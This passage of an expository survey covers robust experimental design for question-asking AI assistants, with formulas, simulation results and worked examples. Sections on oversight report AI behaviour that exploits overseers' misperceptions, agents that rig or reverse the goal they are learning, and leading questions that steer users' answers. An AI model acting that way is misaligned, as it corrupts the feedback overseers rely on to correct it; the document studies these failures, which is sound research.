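For questions at the ends alone, C is infinite and the bound is useless. If the chatbot spreads a tenth of its questions evenly, C is 10 and the first term is already 4.4, although the actual bias error is 0.45. Tang and colleagues leave the question of how tight the bound is to future work. Its main use is to suggest what to look for in a question, and they combine three properties in a criterion called R-IDeA:

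score(q) = gain(q) × [1 − λ D(asked, q) / D(asked)] × S((|f̂(q) − g(q)| − τ) / κ).

The first factor is expected information gain. The second favours representative questions. D(asked) is the distance between the questions asked so far and the cases expected later, and D(asked, q) is that distance after adding q. In the third factor, g is another model that the system trains to fit the answers so far while disagreeing with f̂, and S converts the size of their disagreement into a number between 0 and 1. Someone has to set λ and τ by hand, and κ is fixed at 1 in the experiments.

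The third factor is meant to select questions where the estimation error and the misspecification error have the same sign, so that correcting one also offsets the other. The argument for it has a gap, because it uses the size of a disagreement but ignores its direction. If the truth is 0, the best model predicts 1 and the learned model predicts −10, the disagreement is large but the errors have opposite signs, yet this would still be a good question to ask according to the theorem. The factor is therefore better understood as a rule of thumb that favours questions on which two plausible models disagree.

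Tang and colleagues tested R-IDeA in three simulations.

| Task | Truth | Assumed model | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a curve for x from −4 to 4 | 1 + 2x − 0.5x², plus noise | Straight line | 10 |
| Locate two signal sources | Background 0.4, source strength 0.4 | Background 0.1, source strength 1 | 30 |
| Predict a drug's concentration in blood | One absorption route | Two absorption routes | 10 |

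In the first task, the calculation used for the chatbot gives a bias error of 34.1 for questions at the two ends and 5.7 for an even spread. With the main settings, R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three tasks, ahead of random questions, ordinary information gain and a version without the third factor. In the second and third tasks, its questions were the least representative of any method's, so representativeness can't explain its success there.

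R-IDeA did worse than random questions at some settings: λ = 1 in the source task, and λ = 0.25 in the drug task and in a harder version of the first task. A system that doesn't know the truth can't check which settings work. When the assumed model was correct, the methods mostly ended with similar errors, however unrepresentative their questions were.

### Planning for the worst case

Another approach is to choose questions that would still be informative if the model were somewhat wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature. The experimenter picks a way of choosing designs. Nature then changes the probabilities of goals and answers to make the experiment as uninformative as possible, while keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the experimenter's model within a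 limit.

The solution replaces expected information gain with a measure called Sibson's α-mutual information. For a question with a list of possible answers, it is

gain_α(q) = α/(α − 1) × log₂ Σₐ [Σ_g P(g) P(a | g, q)^α]^(1/α).

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and falls as nature's budget grows. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches ordinary information gain, and as α approaches 0, no question has any value. The matching update also weakens the evidence:

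P(goal | answer) ∝ P(goal) × P(answer | goal)^α.

The next table applies the formula to the shared drive with α = 0.5.

| Question | Ordinary gain (bits) | Robust gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Q2: by date or by client? | 1 | 1 |
| Q2 with 10% errors | 0.531 | 0.322 |
| Q3: does anyone need the drafts? | 0.469 | 0.286 |
| Q3 with 10% errors | 0.211 | 0.108 |

Under the robust measure, Q3 loses much of its score even when the user answers perfectly, while Q2 loses nothing. When α is close to 1, this measure is roughly the ordinary gain minus a penalty for how much the information varies between answers. Both answers to Q2 provide exactly one bit, but most of the information from Q3 comes from a rare "yes". This kind of robustness therefore pushes the assistant further away from Q3, the question that matters most.

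The budget also can't cover a goal the model gives zero probability, because the divergence would be infinite, so the calculation still excludes a user who means only their own files. The weaker update does leave more doubt about the goals the model includes. After a "no" to Q3 with 10% errors, the chance that someone needs the drafts is 3.6% instead of 1.2%, but the assistant would still delete them.

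Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the criterion in two simulations. In the first, they fitted a straight line to data whose noise had heavier tails than the model allowed for. The second was an A/B test, which compares two versions of something by giving each to a group of people, and the counts varied more than the model allowed for. The table shows the root mean square error of the estimates, averaged over 10,000 simulated experiments.

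| α | Line, random designs | Line, chosen designs | A/B test, random designs | A/B test, chosen designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.487 | 0.591 | 0.256 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

In the straight-line example, choosing designs well made a large difference and robustness added little. In the A/B test, the robust method reduced the error by about a third. But in a version with 100 participants, the error was lowest when the criterion assigned no participants to one of the two groups. The estimate for that group then came entirely from the prior. The prior was correct in this simulation, but an experimenter who doubted theirs would be unwise to copy the design.

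α has to be set by hand, and Abdulsamad and colleagues call this choice subjective. Huan and colleagues list the related problem of setting a deviation budget among the field's open questions.

The same paper examines errors in the score itself. If a system has only rough estimates of how informative each question is, it has often overrated the question with the highest estimate. Abdulsamad and colleagues reduce this effect by choosing designs at random, with probabilities that increase with the estimated score but stay close to a starting distribution. On a straight-line problem extended to ten dimensions, the average shortfall from the best design was 0.018, compared with 0.282 for ordinary optimisation with the same number of samples. Their method also requires tuning the precision of the random choice. BED-LLM could also favour overrated questions, though it compares only 15 candidates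 at a time.

### Giving suspicious answers less weight

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, address two specific faults, outliers and wrong assumptions about noise. They replace the probability of an answer with a loss that measures how badly a hypothesis fits it:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × exp(−ω × loss(θ, answer)).

The learning rate ω controls how much the system learns from each answer. When the loss is −log P(answer | θ), setting ω = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting ω = α gives the weaker update from the game against nature.

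They also use the loss to choose questions. The Gibbs expected information gain is

gain(q) = Σₐ w(a | q) × KL(new beliefs after a ‖ old beliefs),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weights w(a | q) add up to 1 and are proportional to the average of exp(−ω × loss) over the old beliefs. An answer that the loss treats as suspicious therefore has less influence on both the choice of question and the conclusion. Huan and colleagues make the general case for changing both steps, since better data is of limited use if the system still interprets it with the faulty model.

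One loss in the paper is designed for outliers. It gives a numerical answer y the weight

ω / √(1 + (y − γ)²/c²),

where γ is the expected answer and c sets the tolerance. An answer three times c away from the expected value gets about a third of the full weight. An earlier way of setting c made it shrink too quickly, so that good answers began to look like outliers. Barlas and colleagues reduce c on a fixed schedule instead.

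The paper tested its method in four simulations: fitting a line, timing drug measurements, locating signal sources, and learning an agent's preferences from choices between two baskets of goods. The method often predicted better than ordinary design when the data contained outliers. Its advantage was smaller or absent when only the noise assumption was wrong, and it learned more slowly in the drug task when the model was correct. R-IDeA, two of whose three creators also worked on this paper, did much worse than the other methods in the drug task whenever the model was wrong.

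The choice of loss and the value of ω both matter, and ω was 1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the four tasks. The schedule for c adds three more numbers to set. In the A/B test, Abdulsamad and colleagues compared the Gibbs criterion with their own. At the setting where both had their lowest errors, the Gibbs criterion divided the participants 39 to 61 and had an error of 0.076, while their criterion left one group empty and had an error of 0.071. The more balanced design seems well worth the slightly higher error.

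Discounting surprising answers can be a mistake when the model is missing something important. Suppose the chatbot has learned a flat line at −1 and the user then rates a medium answer 0. A method designed for outliers would partly ignore that rating, even though it is the only evidence of the curve. As with an unexplained push on a robot arm, it may be more useful to ask what the model is missing.

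### Overseers who misjudge what they see

The answer model can also be wrong because the overseer has a false belief about what they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

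Lang and Forré propose modelling what the overseer believes. They assume that a rating is the sum of the features the overseer thinks are present, weighted by how much the overseer values each one. In one of their examples, an overseer rating code fails to notice a security flaw. If working code is worth 1 to the overseer and a security flaw is worth −5, the overseer rates working code with a hidden flaw at 1.

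If the system has the correct value of 1 for working code and assumes the overseer saw the flaw, it infers that flaws are worth 0. If it correctly models the overseer as having missed the flaw, it learns nothing about flaws from this rating. Many values for flaws would still be consistent with the ratings, and Lang and Forré warn that a system could settle on one that rewards flaws.

One more example can resolve this. If the overseer notices the flaw in another piece of working code and rates it −4, the system can infer that a flaw is worth −5. A system without the belief model would receive ratings of 1 and −4 for apparently similar code, and averaging them would give a flaw a value of −2.5.

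Letting a system choose its questions can make the problem worse. If the system is unsure about security flaws and assumes that people notice them, it will expect to learn a lot from showing people code that contains them. It may therefore ask most often about the cases where its model of people's answers is least accurate. A system that modelled the overseer's beliefs would instead choose code whose flaws the overseer can recognise.

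In their theoretical work, Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify an overseer's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model can be enough if it represents everything the true belief model can and the ratings leave no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but have not tested this.

### Questions that influence the answer

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone needs a set of old drafts, and the assistant asks, "Nobody needs these old drafts any more, do they?" Some users will agree without thinking. If a user says "no" 95% of the time when the drafts are disposable and 50% of the time when someone needs them, the chance that someone needs them after a "no" is 5.5%. An assistant that assumes a 10% error rate for any wording would calculate 1.2%.

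A more serious problem arises when the system can gain from influencing the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. In its example, a child chooses which parent to ask for career advice, then becomes a banker or a doctor depending on the answer. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if that is the goal, and 1 for becoming a doctor if that is the goal.

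| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing a parent | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is independently equally likely to say either | Can change the career, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Determines the career | Riggable |

In the last row, the child isn't really learning, because asking the mother guarantees the easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues show that a riggable agent may even accept a lower reward under every possible goal to influence which goal it ends up with.

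Unriggable learning can still go wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal so that it earns a reward when its opponent wins. The chance that the agent's goal is a win for white stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goal. They propose a "counterfactual" method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

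An assistant that uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about a fixed goal can't expect a question to shift them in a particular direction. The assistant that Dong and colleagues built gets its new beliefs from a language model, so it has no such guarantee. Suppose a leading question makes the model lower the chance that someone needs the drafts from 10% to 5%, whatever the answer. The expected utility of deleting them rises from 4 to 7, so the question appears to be worth 3 even though it reveals nothing. A designer could catch this before the assistant asks by averaging the beliefs estimated for each possible answer, weighted by the answer's probability, and checking that the result matches the current beliefs.

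That check doesn't help when the user has no preference until the assistant asks. Such a user might say yes to either "By date, as usual?" or "By client, as usual?", so the assistant's wording would determine the order. That would be a poor way to make an irreversible decision.

### Applying this to language models

The main experiments on the three robust criteria use regression, physical measurements and simple choices, but none uses dialogue. The closest to dialogue is the choice between two baskets, in which a simulated agent states a preference and the system learns a small set of parameters. So there is little direct evidence about how much these criteria would help a language model that asks questions in plain English.

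The underlying problem probably carries over. BED-LLM uses one language model throughout, so if that model misunderstands how people use a phrase, the mistake can affect both the questions it asks and how it interprets the replies.

Some of the remedies would be easier to transfer than others. The weaker update needs only the answer probabilities that these systems already calculate. With α = 0.5, an answer that is nine times as likely under one goal as under another changes their relative odds by a factor of three instead of nine. CA-BED's tolerance of unexpected answers is a similar remedy. The loss for outliers is harder to apply because it requires answers that vary continuously, so Barlas and colleagues could not use it even for the choice between baskets.

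R-IDeA requires an estimate of which cases will come up later. A developer collecting comparisons for a reward model could get this estimate from a log of users' requests. An assistant about to tidy one drive has no such log, but it could use its list of the files it plans to change.

Huan and colleagues suggest adding some randomness, or spreading observations more widely, to protect against a wrong model. Random questions in plain English would mostly be useless, like the one about the odd note, but randomly chosen files are easy for a user to judge. Suppose the assistant shows the user five random drafts from a set before deleting the whole set. If half of the drafts belong to colleagues, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five does, and the user can then tell the assistant to leave that draft alone. If colleagues own only one draft in a hundred, the chance is about 5%.
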